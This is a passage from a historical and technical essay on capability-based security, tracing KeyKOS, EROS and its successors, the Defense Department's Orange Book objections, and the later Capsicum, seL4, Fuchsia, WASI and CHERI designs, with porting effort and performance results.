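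Key Logic took over development of KeyKOS in 1985 and acquired the patent application from McDonnell Douglas. It later gave three outside parties, apparently investors, a security interest in the patent. The company sold KeyKOS partly as a foundation for processing transactions. Its software could save several transactions in a single disk write, which CICS, IBM's widely used transaction system, could not do. Key Logic also developed an add-on called KeySAFE, designed to meet a higher level of the US Defense Department's security criteria than C2, the rating IBM obtained for the AS/400.

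The original kernel was written in IBM assembly language. In 1988 Key Logic began rewriting it in C and, after ten person-months, had it running on a machine from the ARIX Corporation. The company set the project aside until July 1990, and by October the new kernel worked on the Omron workstation. It had about 20,000 lines of C and needed as little as 100 kilobytes of memory, so neither size nor dependence on IBM's hardware was an obstacle to wider use.

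The new version had few users. Mark Miller, who knew the developers, told Schnabel that the Omron computer "did not see much use". A later port of KeyKOS, called GuardOS, ran on Sun's computers. By 2001 Agorics had licensed the system and its patents for online business services and was hosting the old manuals on its website with permission from Key Logic's officers.

Slow domain crossings do not explain this outcome. Frantz's account suggests instead that a customer who ran one custom application on an entire machine had little use for the system's most distinctive feature, because there were no rivals on that machine to guard against. Such a customer could still value the system's reliability, but businesses could also buy reliability from IBM, along with far more software.

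KeyKOS was also hard to explain. Rajunas and colleagues acknowledged that newcomers found its vocabulary confusing and had asked for more standard terms. They kept the original terms, arguing that the concepts really were different. Six years later, Bomberger and colleagues still had to begin by introducing three ideas they thought most Unix programmers would find unfamiliar.

### EROS on the PC

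At the University of Pennsylvania, Jonathan Shapiro, who had helped write the 1992 paper on KeyKOS, redesigned the system for PCs as EROS, the Extremely Reliable Operating System. In their conference slides, Shapiro, Smith and Farber listed five priorities, with security and integrity first and performance last. EROS kept the single-level store and could recover from a failure in under 30 seconds.

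A checkpoint can save data damaged by an error, and restarting the machine then restores the damage. KeyKOS's demonstrations did not show this danger. To avoid saving a bad state, the EROS kernel checked its data for consistency and stopped quickly when it found a problem.

EROS took two techniques from KeyKOS that made capabilities fast on ordinary processors. One used the processor's paging hardware. A program's memory was a tree of nodes with pages at the ends. Since each node had 16 slots, one node could cover 16 pages, or 64 kilobytes, and a node above it could cover 16 times as much. Suppose a program in a one-megabyte memory reads the byte at address 219,836:

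1. Each slot in the top node covers 65,536 bytes. The address is in the range of slot 3, which begins at 196,608.
2. Slot 3 holds a capability for a second node, in which each slot covers one page of 4,096 bytes. The address is in the range of slot 5, which begins at 217,088.
3. Slot 5 holds a capability for a page. The byte is at position 2,748 in that page.
4. The kernel checks that the capabilities allow reading, and records the page's location in the page table that the processor uses.

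Later reads from the same page used the page table and did not involve the kernel. CAP had needed its capability unit to store the results of similar searches. By the time of KeyKOS, ordinary computers had hardware that could do this, but only for whole pages, whereas a segment on CAP could be as small as one word. Because the page table only copied information from the nodes, the kernel had to remove any entries that depended on a capability when that capability changed in its node.

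The other technique, called preparing a capability, made it faster to find an object. Hardy's patent describes how KeyKOS did this. An unprepared capability contained the object's disk address and the number of times the system had reused that address. When a program first used the capability, the kernel brought the object into memory and compared the capability's count with the current one. If they differed, the original object no longer existed, and the kernel erased the capability.

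If the counts matched, the kernel replaced the disk address and count with the object's location in memory, so later uses could go straight there. The kernel also linked all the prepared capabilities for an object so that it could find them and change them back when the object returned to disk. System 250 had also kept two forms of each capability, but it converted every capability in a segment whenever the segment moved, while KeyKOS converted only those that programs used.

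### What the Linux comparison tested

*EROS* (Shapiro, Smith and Farber, 1999) reports that basic operations generally took about as long on EROS as similar ones did on Linux, although many people had expected a system with capabilities and a single-level store to be slow. These operations included sending a message from one program to another, which is how EROS crossed between domains. The results are good evidence that a capability kernel could be competitive on a PC without special hardware.

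The tests measured single operations, but a capability system may need more operations to do the same job. An application divided into ten small domains would exchange many messages where a Linux program would make ordinary procedure calls. KeyNIX had been slow at opening files for this reason, even though each domain crossing was fast. Stanford's lecturers think capability systems will not overcome this disadvantage, because processor makers design their chips to run common software quickly rather than to switch often between programs.

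EROS had hardly any complete applications with which to settle the question. Shapiro wrote in 2019 that KeyKOS and its successors had never had enough of them to allow a sensible comparison.

### Interest without applications

In June 1999, the open-source advocate Raymond (1999) recommended EROS on the Linux developers' mailing list. He had come to believe that the successor to Unix would probably resemble EROS. Cox (1999), a leading Linux programmer, replied that he did not think EROS was a bad concept but had questions about how well it worked.

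In another reply, tytso (1999) argued that capabilities would destroy any hope of complying with the POSIX standard, because the calls that open, delete and rename files and accept network connections would each need an extra argument for the capability. tytso did welcome one effect of this change, that programs could no longer use the super-user's powers by accident.

KeyNIX had already shown that the objection was too strong, since it used keepers to run Unix programs without changing the calls they made. But the objection does apply to programs meant to benefit from capabilities. Programmers would have to decide which capabilities each part needs and pass them explicitly, which would mean rewriting much of the existing software.

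Shapiro (1999) described EROS as "quite fast" but with "minimal applications". It still lacked the software for connecting to the internet, and he planned to convert the kernel from C++ to C before adding it. Linux already had a large body of Unix software and many contributors. A developer who chose EROS would have had to write basic parts of the system before starting on an application.

### CapROS and Coyotos

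CapROS, one of two successors to EROS, stayed close to the KeyKOS design. Charlie Landau, who had worked on KeyKOS since its early years, was still maintaining the CapROS code in 2020. He told Schnabel that it could run on real hardware, "but none that is currently available". A small project has to keep adapting its system to new processors and devices, even if the design needs no special hardware.

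Shapiro changed much more in Coyotos. While working on commercial applications at his company, the EROS Group, he had found that the older design made programming harder than necessary. A program could use only 16 capabilities directly and needed extra kernel calls to store or fetch others. This was awkward in modern programming languages, where procedures call one another and each expects to save its own values. Coyotos let programs keep capabilities in special pages of their own address space.

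Coyotos also changed how domains communicated. In KeyKOS and EROS, a domain that sent a message had to wait until the receiver was ready, which caused trouble for device drivers. Shapiro gave the example of a terminal with one domain for input and another for output:

1. The output domain is busy sending text to the screen.
2. The user presses Control-S to pause the text.
3. The input domain sends the output domain a message telling it to stop.
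4. The output domain is not ready for messages, so the kernel makes the input domain wait while the text keeps coming.

The same weakness had slowed pipes on KeyNIX. Coyotos added a notification, a brief signal that could interrupt a busy domain without making the sender wait. Shapiro's group had also needed such a signal for fast networking.

These changes addressed obstacles to writing software for the system, but Coyotos did not gain many applications either. In 2020 Shapiro still recommended it over KeyKOS to a hobbyist who wanted to build a capability system for fun. The source code of both Coyotos and CapROS remains public. Shapiro thought many of the family's most important ideas had survived in seL4, a later kernel from Australia.

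## The security arguments against capabilities

KeyKOS and EROS had few users partly because they had few applications. Some security specialists, especially those advising the US Department of Defense, also doubted that capabilities could protect secrets at all. Their doubts mattered because the department was writing the standard it would use to judge whether computers were secure.

### Boebert's leak

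The department wanted computers to enforce its rules for classified documents, in which every person has a clearance and every document a classification. Under the two rules for programs, a program may read only what is at or below its own level and may write only at or above that level. The second rule, the *-property (pronounced "star property"), guards against programs with hidden code. When a cleared user runs such a program, it can read secrets but cannot write them anywhere that uncleared people can read.

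In 1984 Earl Boebert claimed that no computer could enforce the *-property if capabilities were its only control on access. Miller and colleagues reconstructed his example in *Capability Myths Demolished*. It has a low-level program called Alice, a high-level program called Bob, and a segment of memory at each level. A trusted part of the system issues capabilities that follow the two rules:

| | Low segment | High segment |
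|---|---|---|
| **Alice (low)** | read, write | write |
| **Bob (high)** | read | read, write |

The leak then takes four steps:

1. Alice stores her capability for writing to the low segment in the low segment itself.
2. Bob, who may read that segment, picks up the capability.
3. Bob reads a secret from the high segment.
4. Bob uses Alice's capability to write the secret to the low segment, where Alice can read it.

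The second step works only if the right to read a segment's data also allows loading capabilities from it. Most capability systems, including System 250, CAP, Hydra and KeyKOS, treated these as different operations. Miller and colleagues therefore split reading into two rights, one for data and one for capabilities, and did the same for writing. The trusted issuer grants rights to move capabilities only within a level, so Bob can still read Alice's data but cannot load her capability. A formal proof published in 2000 covers any system that controls the two kinds of transfer separately.

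Boebert's argument holds for systems such as Amoeba, whose capabilities are ordinary data. A machine with tagged memory could also be vulnerable if the right to read a segment always included the right to load the capabilities in it.

The other remedy is to check each transfer. When Bob tries to load or use a capability, the system can compare his clearance with the rules and refuse if they forbid it. Karger and Gong both proposed capability systems with extra access checks, which Miller and colleagues thought unnecessary.

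Separating the rights means that Alice can no longer pass Bob even a harmless read-only capability, and he has to get it from the trusted issuer instead. The issuer also has to know everyone's clearance, so a capability system still needs something like labels to apply the military's rules.

Access control lists (ACLs) fail the same test without labels. In an example from *A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems* (Jordan, 1987), a user called Doe has a secret file whose ACL admits only him. Another user, Drake, writes a useful program with hidden code and persuades Doe to run it. The program runs with Doe's authority, so it can copy the secret into a file that Drake can read. Jordan, who worked at the government's National Computer Security Center, acknowledged that capabilities could limit such a program to the objects its user gave it.

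### Taking access back

David Redell, who had worked on CAL-TSS, studied revocation for his doctorate at Berkeley. In *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, Redell (1974) pointed out that trust changes, for example when an employee leaves a company or a customer falls behind on rent for a program. Giving the holder a weaker capability does not help, because the holder can keep the old one.

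Revoking a capability is difficult, and several simple remedies fail. The owner could search the holder's memory and delete the capability, but the holder may have passed on copies. A flag that forbade copying would stop a program from passing the capability even to a procedure it called. The owner could give the object a new identifier, but that would also cut off every other holder.

Redell's answer was to grant access through a go-between, which he called a link segment. Suppose a company shares a customer file with a contractor, who shares it with a subcontractor:

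1. The company creates a link and stores in it a capability to read and write the file. It gives the contractor an "indirect" capability, which leads to the link.
2. The contractor creates a second link and stores in it a read-only copy of that indirect capability. The subcontractor receives an indirect capability for the second link.
3. When the subcontractor uses the file, the system follows both links. It allows only the rights it finds at every stage, so the subcontractor can read the file but not change it.
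4. If the contractor dismisses the subcontractor, the contractor destroys the second link and keeps his or her own access.
5. If the company ends the contract, it destroys the first link. The contractor, the subcontractor and anyone to whom they passed copies all lose access.

The system never hands over the capability inside a link, so nobody can keep it and bypass the link later. The contractor can also cut off the subcontractor without asking the company, which it couldn't do with an ACL that only the company could edit.

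Miller and colleagues describe the same method using a pair of small forwarding objects. One passes messages on to the real object, and the owner keeps the other as a switch to turn the first one off. An ordinary program can do this on most capability systems, but every use then requires an extra domain crossing. Redell noted that when a program reads a single word of memory, the crossing would probably take much longer than the access.

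Link segments avoid the crossing, but the system has to follow the whole chain at every use and fills up with tiny segments. A programmer could also accidentally create a chain that led back to itself and trapped the system in an endless loop. Redell therefore proposed building revocation into the lowest level of the system. Later systems such as KeyKOS and EROS reduced the delay by storing the results of recent searches. However, adding a link does not affect direct capabilities already in circulation.

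Revocation remains a problem in hardware. *Capstone* (2023), a proposal for a new kind of capability processor, criticizes CHERI-style capabilities because they generally allow only irrevocable delegation.

Systems with permission lists have a milder version of the problem. Many check the list only once, when a program first asks for an object. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a memoir of his work on the Defense Department's standard, Schaefer recalls that Multics could immediately cancel access it had already granted. Designers of other systems thought this required too many resources and applied revocation only to new requests. Jordan adds that a user may already have copied the information, in which case revocation hides only later changes.

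### Who can open this file?

If a confidential salary file protected by an ACL leaks, investigators can check the list to see who could have read it. *Access Control*, a computer science text from UCLA, adds that an administrator can change who has access just by changing the list, because nothing else can grant access.

In a capability system, the investigators would have to search every C-list, including those on disk. Some capabilities would lead to the file only through links or other services. Each capability would belong to a program, so the investigators would also have to work out which user that program was serving. Jordan thought it was generally impossible to find every user with access in a pure capability system, and judged ACLs the most flexible and usable mechanism that existing technology allowed.

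Redell's links do not solve this problem. A company that made a separate link for each recipient would have a record of its own grants but not of what the recipients did with them. Organizations hire, clear and dismiss people, so their administrators need a list of people. Miller and colleagues recognize this attraction of ACLs.

Capabilities make it easier to find out what a program can reach, because an inspector can start from its C-list. In an ACL system, the inspector would have to check the list on every file. This difference matters more when a program has been tampered with and someone has to work out what damage it could do. An ACL's record of who can read a file is also less complete than it looks, since Drake got the contents of Doe's file even though its list named only Doe.

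Capabilities also raise a practical difficulty, since a busy machine might hold many thousands of them and someone has to decide where each one goes. Supporters reply that people can grant access through things they already do. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog, quotes Norm Hardy's advice, "don't separate designation from authority." Opening a letter in a text editor could work like this:

1. The user clicks "Open". A trusted part of the operating system, rather than the editor, displays the list of files.
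2. The user chooses the letter.
3. The operating system gives the editor a capability for that one file.

The user has granted access without seeing a token or answering a question about permissions. This works well for a program that opens one document at a time. It helps less with a backup program that runs at night and needs thousands of files, because someone still has to approve that access in advance and review it later. The dialog also doesn't provide a list of everyone who can access the letter, so the system would have to keep one separately.

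### The Orange Book and PSOS

The Defense Department published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover, in August 1983. A revised version became mandatory for the department's own evaluations in December 1985. The criteria ranked systems from D, the lowest class, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1.

The standard suited systems that identified users. Its basic requirements included deciding each access by who was asking and what that person was cleared to see, labeling objects with their sensitivity, and keeping records that traced actions to the person responsible (Department of Defense, 1985). Systems rated B3 or higher also needed ACLs that could name people to be denied access. Schaefer writes that the ACL requirement went into B3 largely by elimination, because the neighboring classes already had enough difficult new requirements.

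The 1985 version also called for controls to "limit propagation of access rights," according to *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a summary of the changes. This requirement was awkward for any system that let holders pass on capabilities freely. To obtain a C2 rating, IBM removed access rights from the pointers in AS/400 customers' programs.

The Orange Book did not forbid capabilities, and Key Logic designed KeySAFE to meet one of its higher classes. But a vendor had to add user identities, labels and audit records to a kernel that might not represent users at all. Schaefer describes a similar difficulty with two systems that ran several virtual machines on one computer. Both met the A1 requirements for design and proof but would still have received a D, because their kernels could not identify which person inside a virtual machine was using a file.

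The department had itself paid for a capability design in the 1970s, the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS), from the Stanford Research Institute. Capabilities were its only protection mechanism. The designers divided the system into layers, none of which depended on the layers above, and specified it in a formal language so that they could prove its security mathematically. But PSOS remained a design. According to Schaefer, it left open how to create the first capability and set the system up securely. It also had no procedure for examining who held which capabilities and deciding whether the system was secure.

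Similar questions came up when Susan Rajunas led an evaluation of Tymshare's GNOSIS, the forerunner of KeyKOS, against an early draft of the criteria. She argued well for the strength of its mechanisms, but the evaluators could not see how to hold individuals accountable. A workshop on criteria for capability systems did not resolve these questions. Around this time, Schaefer heard Lampson remark that capability systems "are the way of the future—and they always will be."

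Schaefer, who in 1982 became chief scientist at the center responsible for the Orange Book, says he asked Boebert to write a paper showing that pure capability systems could not guarantee confinement. But Boebert also led the Secure Ada Target, a project based on PSOS, so he was not simply an opponent of capabilities. His paper appeared a year after the Orange Book, so it did more to defend the standard's approach than to shape it.

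Missing out on high ratings probably hurt capability vendors less than they might have feared, because the market for highly rated systems was poor. Evaluations took so long that some products' hardware became obsolete and their vendors abandoned them. When the Air Force wanted to specify a B2 system, a procurement officer refused because only Multics qualified. Most managers at the evaluation center would not use the products it approved.

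Labels could be as hard to use as capabilities. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that the Pentagon used during the Vietnam War, gave each new file the highest classification of any file its author had opened in that session. Only people with access to all of those files could open the new one. Often only one person could, and some users could not reopen files they had just closed.

A generation after the Orange Book, Schaefer found essentially no commercial systems in use that offered as much protection as the B2 version of Multics. Ordinary Unix did not fit the standard either, since its nine permission bits could not satisfy even the C2 rules on naming individuals, except on a machine with very few users. The Orange Book made it harder to sell capability systems to the government, but it does not explain why everyone else bought Unix and Windows.

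### What the 2003 rebuttal left open

Miller and colleagues trace the mistaken beliefs about capabilities to a popular comparison with keys, which people can copy and give to anyone they meet. In the systems they defend, Alice can pass Bob a capability only if she already has one for sending him messages, so withholding that one confines her. A capability can refer to another program as well as to a file, which makes forwarding objects possible.

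"Capability Myths Demolished" quotes papers from 1988 to 2001 to show that researchers still believed capabilities could not provide confinement or revocation. It suggests that such claims scared people away, but names no vendor that rejected capabilities for this reason. The claims also came too late to explain some of the failures. CAL-TSS and C.mmp had both shut down before Boebert's 1984 paper appeared, and the Intel 432 was already selling badly.

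"Capability Myths Demolished" is convincing about what capability systems can do, but less so about what was practical. It lists Hydra among the systems to which the objection about revocation does not apply, yet Hydra's designers listed the lack of revocation as a fault. A programmer could presumably have written a forwarding procedure to make access revocable, but each use would have added one of Hydra's slow protected calls.

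Confinement is also harder to check than their account suggests. They say that an inspector need only confirm that a group of objects has no connection to the rest of the system. But a program that prints or uses a network needs such connections, so the inspector must also judge the programs at the other end. KeyKOS factories identified these connections but left that judgment to a person.

Miller and colleagues argue that least authority requires separate permissions for each running program and for each object, but acknowledge that these are not sufficient. CAP had both, and Cook still found many programs with more privileges than they needed. Miller and colleagues do not discuss how an administrator would find everyone with access to a file, or how a system would trace a program's actions to a person, as the Orange Book required.

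## Capsicum, CHERI and other capability designs since 2010

EROS made capabilities fast on ordinary PCs but had hardly any applications. Around 2010, researchers at Cambridge and their partners instead added capabilities to an operating system and to processors that people already used, so that old software would keep running and programmers could convert it gradually. These designs are called hybrid capability systems. The two main ones are Capsicum, which extends the FreeBSD version of Unix, and CHERI, which extends conventional processors. Robert Watson of Cambridge and Ben Laurie of Google worked on both.

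### Capability mode in FreeBSD

Capsicum builds on file descriptors, which already work much like capabilities. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) identified two weaknesses in them. A program could ignore its descriptors and open any of its user's files by name. A descriptor also gave its holder more power than it seemed to. For example, a program with a read-only descriptor could still change the file's permissions.

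Capability mode deals with the first weakness. After a program calls `cap_enter`, the kernel rejects any request that refers to a file, a network address or another process by its system-wide name. The program cannot leave this mode, and neither can any process it creates. The program can still open files inside a directory if it holds a descriptor for that directory. With a descriptor for `/lib`, it can open `libc.so.7` but not `../etc/passwd`.

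To address the second weakness, Capsicum wraps a file descriptor in a capability that lists which of about 60 rights the holder has. A program can make a weaker capability from one it holds, but not a stronger one. Programs that never call `cap_enter` run as before.

Watson and colleagues tried this on tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic as text. It has to interpret data from strangers, and attackers had found many flaws in it. The adapted program works like this:

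1. It starts with all the user's authority and opens the network device.
2. It calls `cap_enter`. This call and its error message are the only two lines the developers had to add.
3. It reads packets from the device and prints them. An attacker who takes control at this stage cannot open the user's files.

With only those two lines added, tcpdump could still read what the user typed at the terminal, so the developers added a few more lines to prevent this. It also could not look up the names of the computers whose traffic it captured, because its lookup library did not open its configuration file until the first lookup, when the kernel was already blocking such requests. The developers switched to a separate service that did the lookups for tcpdump. They reported that the whole change took around ten lines and that they could not measure any slowdown.

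The compression program gzip was harder to adapt because it opens files throughout its run. Watson and colleagues split it into two processes, one to open files and one to compress them, which added 409 lines of code, or about 16 percent. Each run took 2.37 milliseconds longer, whatever the size of the file. The new version seemed faster at first because the developers had forgotten to pass the user's chosen compression level to the second process, a mistake that the compiler could not detect.

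Watson and colleagues also adapted Chromium, the browser on which Google Chrome is based, to use Capsicum with about 100 lines of code. Chromium's protection on Windows took 22,350 lines and still let a compromised part of the browser contact any server on the internet. But Google had already done the hardest part of the work by dividing Chromium into processes with limited access. Watson and colleagues considered the difficulty of dividing programs the largest problem with Capsicum and similar systems.

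FreeBSD has included Capsicum since version 9, released in 2012. Linux, which has far more users, did not adopt it.

### seL4, Fuchsia and WASI

Other capability designs have found users mainly where one company controls most of the software. seL4 is a small kernel from Australia whose developers proved mathematically that its code matches its specification. A US military research project used it in an unmanned helicopter, and the Chinese carmaker NIO built a vehicle operating system on it. Like CAL-TSS, seL4 is only a kernel, so its users have to supply device drivers and file systems or run Linux on top of it. LWN, a Linux news site, mentions a newer version for CHERI processors.

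Google designed Fuchsia, a complete operating system, around capabilities. In 2021 it began installing Fuchsia on Nest Hub smart displays that customers already owned. Google supplied the displays' software itself, so it could replace the operating system without asking outside developers to change anything. Replacing the operating system on phones would have been much harder, because phone owners expect to run Android applications.

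WASI is a system interface for WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs that first ran in web browsers. A WASI program starts with no access to files and can use only the directories that its host passes to it. Companies such as Fastly use WebAssembly to run many customers' code on shared servers. Early versions lacked features that ordinary programs need, including full support for network connections. The *Weekly Tech Report* (2026), a personal technical digest, described the third version as stable in March 2026.

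### What a CHERI capability contains

Capsicum controls what a program can ask of the operating system. CHERI, short for Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions, controls what each part of a program can do with memory. Cambridge and SRI International, the institute that had designed PSOS, started the project in 2010. CHERI replaces the plain addresses in a program's pointers with capabilities. On a 64-bit processor, each capability takes up 128 bits plus a hidden tag bit:

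| Part | What it records |
|---|---|
| **Address** | the place in memory the pointer currently refers to |
| **Bounds** | where the permitted range begins and ends |
| **Permissions** | whether the holder may read, write or execute, and whether it may load or store other capabilities |
| **Seal** | whether the capability is locked |
| **Tag** | whether this is a genuine capability |

*Secure Rewind and Discard on ARM Morello* (2024) explains that, as on IBM's System/38, an ordinary write to any part of a capability clears its tag. Because loading capabilities requires a separate permission, a system can prevent Boebert's leak, in which a program with a high clearance picks up a capability while reading data at a lower level.

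The address alone takes 64 bits, so two complete bounds would not fit in the remaining space. CHERI's designers compressed the bounds, which usually start with the same digits as the address. In decimal, for example, if a buffer runs from 7,340,100 to 7,340,160 and the pointer is at 7,340,120, the capability can store just the last three digits of each bound, because the processor can take the rest from the address. For a very large object, the capability drops the final digits instead, so the object has to begin and end at round numbers. If a program moves a pointer far outside its bounds, the processor can no longer work out the bounds, so it clears the tag.

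System 250 and the Intel 432 had to look up an object's location in a table, whereas a CHERI capability contains everything the processor needs to check an access. *PICASSO* (2026), which proposes an improvement to CHERI, points out that this removes the bottleneck of a central table.

A program can create a capability only from one it already holds, and the new one cannot have wider bounds or more permissions. For example, a program that can read and write a block of 1,000 bytes can make a capability that only allows reading the first 100. A program that receives this second capability cannot extend it to 200 bytes or add write permission. When the machine starts, the operating system holds capabilities for all of memory, and every other program's capabilities are derived from those.

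### Stopping a buffer overflow

A buffer overflow happens when a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. For example, a C program might store a user's name in a 16-byte block at addresses 1,600 to 1,615, and record whether the user is an administrator in a separate block starting at 1,616. If the programmer forgot to check the length of the name, an attacker could send 17 characters, hoping that the last one will overwrite the administrator setting.

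1. When the program requests the first block, the memory allocator makes a capability for it from a capability for a much larger area. The new capability allows reading and writing, but only from 1,600 to 1,615.
2. The program copies the first 16 characters into the block. For each one, the processor checks the tag, the permission to write and the bounds.
3. The program moves its pointer to 1,616. The processor allows this because C programs often move a pointer just past the end of a block without using it.
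4. The program tries to write the 17th character. The address is outside the bounds, so the processor raises an exception and does not write anything.
5. The operating system sends the program a signal, which normally ends it. The administrator setting has not changed.

On a conventional processor, the 17th character would have gone into the second block and the program would have carried on.

CHERI would not always stop this attack. If the name and the administrator setting were parts of a single record, the compiler would by default set the bounds around the whole record, and the overflow would succeed. Tighter bounds are available but break some existing programs. The attacker can also still crash the program. In *Biting the CHERI bullet*, a study for Britain's Ministry of Defence, Faily (2025) warned that a sudden stop could itself be dangerous, depending on what the software does.

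### Compartments and freed memory

CHERI can also divide a program into compartments, each with its own domain. A photo viewer could put its image decoder in a compartment with capabilities only for the compressed file and the memory for the finished picture. An attacker who took over the decoder with a malicious image could not reach the rest of the viewer's memory.

Code outside a compartment calls it through a sealed entry capability. The caller can only jump to this capability, not change it or use it to read the compartment's memory. The jump unseals the capability and starts the compartment's code at a fixed point. Dennis and Van Horn's entry capabilities served the same purpose in 1966.

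Compartments can share a single address space, so switching between them should be quicker than switching between Unix processes. Watson, Laurie and Richardson (2021), in *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem*, cited early research predicting that messages between compartments would travel roughly 30 times as fast. But software support for compartments has lagged. Teams in Faily's study could not find adequate instructions for using them, and attendees at a meeting of CHERI developers and users did not seem to agree on what the term meant.

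A compartment alone does not stop a program from opening the user's files by name. Watson, Laurie and Richardson assumed that Capsicum would prevent this. A program that is only recompiled for CHERI is much harder to hijack, but it keeps all its ambient authority.

Freeing memory raises the old problem of revocation. After a program frees a block, it may still hold capabilities for it, and could misuse them once the allocator has given the block to something else. In CHERI, the allocator can set freed blocks aside while the system searches memory for capabilities that refer to them and clears those capabilities' tags. Wilkes and Needham had expected tagged memory to require searches like this. CHERI's designers did not want to add an intermediary such as Redell's links, which would require a lookup on every access. *PICASSO* aims to make protection against such misuse practical for programs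 that allocate millions of blocks.

### Running old code

A program gets CHERI's full protection when every pointer in it is a capability. CHERI's developers call this pure-capability code. Many CHERI processors also have a hybrid mode, in which a program can mix capabilities with ordinary addresses. When old code uses an ordinary address, the processor checks it against a default capability in a special register. If this capability covers all the program's memory, the old code runs as it always did, but CHERI doesn't protect its individual objects.

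CheriBSD, a version of FreeBSD for CHERI, uses both pure-capability and hybrid code. According to the project's page *CheriABI desktop environment (experimental)*, its installer offers a pure-capability desktop with a hybrid version of the Chromium browser. Chromium most needed protection because browsers handle more hostile data than most programs, but it was also among the hardest programs to convert.

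*CHERI standardisation* (Kurd, 2025) lists hybrid mode as optional in the planned standard for RISC-V, an open processor design that any company may use. A manufacturer whose customers have no old programs to run could leave hybrid mode out.

### The speed of Morello

Until 2022, CHERI ran only in emulators and on slow reprogrammable chips called FPGAs. Arm, whose designs are in nearly all mobile phones, then produced Morello, a prototype with four processor cores running at 2.5 gigahertz. Morello was part of Digital Security by Design, a UK program worth £187 million, of which Arm committed more than £50 million, according to the University of Cambridge.

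Arm had only 12 months to design Morello, so it modified an existing processor. Capabilities increased the area of the processor cores and their caches by less than 6 percent.

Watson, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture*, measured how much longer programs took when they used capabilities for every pointer. They ran part of SPECint 2006, a standard set of test programs, with its smaller "training" inputs. To try out improvements after Arm had manufactured the chip, they used FPGA copies of the design. The first figure in this table comes from CTSRD-CHERI's *Initial results*, the project's online account of the same work:

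| Code and processor | Extra running time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pure-capability code, original Morello design | 28.01% |
| Code that avoids a weakness in how Morello predicts jumps | 14.97% |
| Same code, after fixing a delay in one of the processor's checks | 7.40% |
| Same code, after also making more room for pending writes | 5.70% |
| Estimate for an optimized future processor | 1.8–3.0% |

Each figure is an average over the test programs. The first two apply to the design Arm manufactured. The researchers predicted the last by running ordinary code with its pointers padded to twice their normal size. The team, which included Arm engineers and CHERI's designers, warned that Morello's speed was not a good guide to how fast a commercial chip would be.

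Even the worst average is far smaller than the slowdown from the 432's object design. But programs that use many pointers slow down more than average. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026), which tested Morello for database work, notes that doubling pointer size halves the number of pointers that fit in the processor's cache. One team in Faily's study saw a networking package's throughput fall by up to 35 percent at times, though it was unclear whether CHERI, Morello or the conversion caused this.

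### Porting a desktop

Watson, Laurie and Richardson spent three months in 2021 converting a Unix desktop to pure-capability code. The desktop included parts of the X11 window system, the Qt programming libraries and the KDE desktop, with an image viewer and a document reader. They compiled more than 6 million lines of C and C++ and had to change 1,584 of them, or 0.026 percent, for CHERI. They changed a few hundred more so the software would run without components they had left out.

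Sixty KDE libraries, totalling 620,000 lines, needed no changes to their C++ code. Most of the work was in Qt. Its interpreter for the language used in the desktop's menus and windows often stored pointers in integer variables. This removed the bounds and the tag, and the program crashed much later when it tried to use the pointer. The researchers added a compiler warning that found such mistakes before the program ran.

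The low total partly reflects the choice of software. Earlier projects had changed about 0.1 percent of lines in other programs and 1.4 percent in the FreeBSD kernel. The desktop consisted mostly of fairly modern C++, which relies less on the pointer tricks that cause trouble on capability hardware. The study left out complete web browsers, office suites and graphics drivers. Much of the software had few automated tests, so some faults may have gone unnoticed.

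Faily's study gives a better idea of what outside programmers experienced. Fifteen teams from companies and universities spent up to 12 months moving software relevant to defence to Morello. One team converted a library of 216,650 lines by adding ten lines and changing 39, but those counts don't reflect the time it took to find the right lines. A widely used build tool relied on pointer size to distinguish 32-bit machines from 64-bit ones, which did not work with Morello's 128-bit pointers. Teams also struggled with missing Python packages, outdated instructions and debuggers that could not show where a compartment had crashed.

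The teams did find benefits. CHERI's tools caught memory errors that others had missed, and one team suggested testing software on Morello even if it would run on ordinary processors. But Faily called the claim that old C programs need only minimal changes "contestable".

### How many past flaws would CHERI have stopped?

*Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (Joly, ElSherei and Amar, 2020), by Microsoft's security team, gives one of the main estimates of how many memory-safety flaws CHERI would stop. The team reviewed those reported to Microsoft in 2019 and concluded that CHERI, combined with other protections, would have stopped at least two thirds of them. Grisenthwaite (2022), of Arm, explained that the team counted a flaw as stopped if Microsoft would no longer have needed to issue a security update for it.

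*About CHERI* (Moore, 2025) quotes a Microsoft figure that about 70 percent of the flaws the company fixed from 2006 to 2018 involved memory safety. If the proportion was similar in 2019, CHERI and the other protections would have stopped a little under half of all flaws. The rest would include logic errors, such as failing to check whether a user may see a record.

Microsoft's team also attacked CheriBSD and wrote working exploits for it. They found that CHERI was very good at stopping overflows but needed more help with freed memory and with programs that treat one kind of data as another. *Mon CHÉRI* (2024) adds that CHERI does not prevent a program from reading memory before anything has been stored there. Faily calculated that CHERI, with default settings, dealt with only two of the top ten flaws on a widely used list at the time.

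Watson, Laurie and Richardson made higher estimates for their desktop, where they thought CHERI would probably have stopped 91 percent of past flaws in X11, 82 percent in Qt, 43 percent in KDE and all 22 of those they reviewed in supporting libraries. These figures depend on programmers also dividing the software into compartments, which the researchers had only sketched on a whiteboard. Memory protection alone would probably have stopped 8 of the 22 library flaws, including every one that might have let an attacker run code. Compartments were needed in the libraries mainly to keep one failure from crashing an entire application.

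Both studies assessed past flaws rather than attacking systems in use. Neither could show how attackers would adapt if CHERI became common.

### Standards and chips

By late 2026, companies had begun to order CHERI chips, but few people used them. The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) found that most organizations were still evaluating the technology, building prototypes or running early pilots. The alliance promotes CHERI, so it had no reason to understate adoption.

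RISC-V International, which manages the RISC-V design, hoped to approve a CHERI standard by the end of September 2025 (*CHERI Ratification Plan*). It was still working on the standard that November, and in early 2026 the alliance listed incomplete standardization as a barrier. In January, Richardson (2026), a Google engineer, proposed the first steps toward supporting the standard in the main version of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools.

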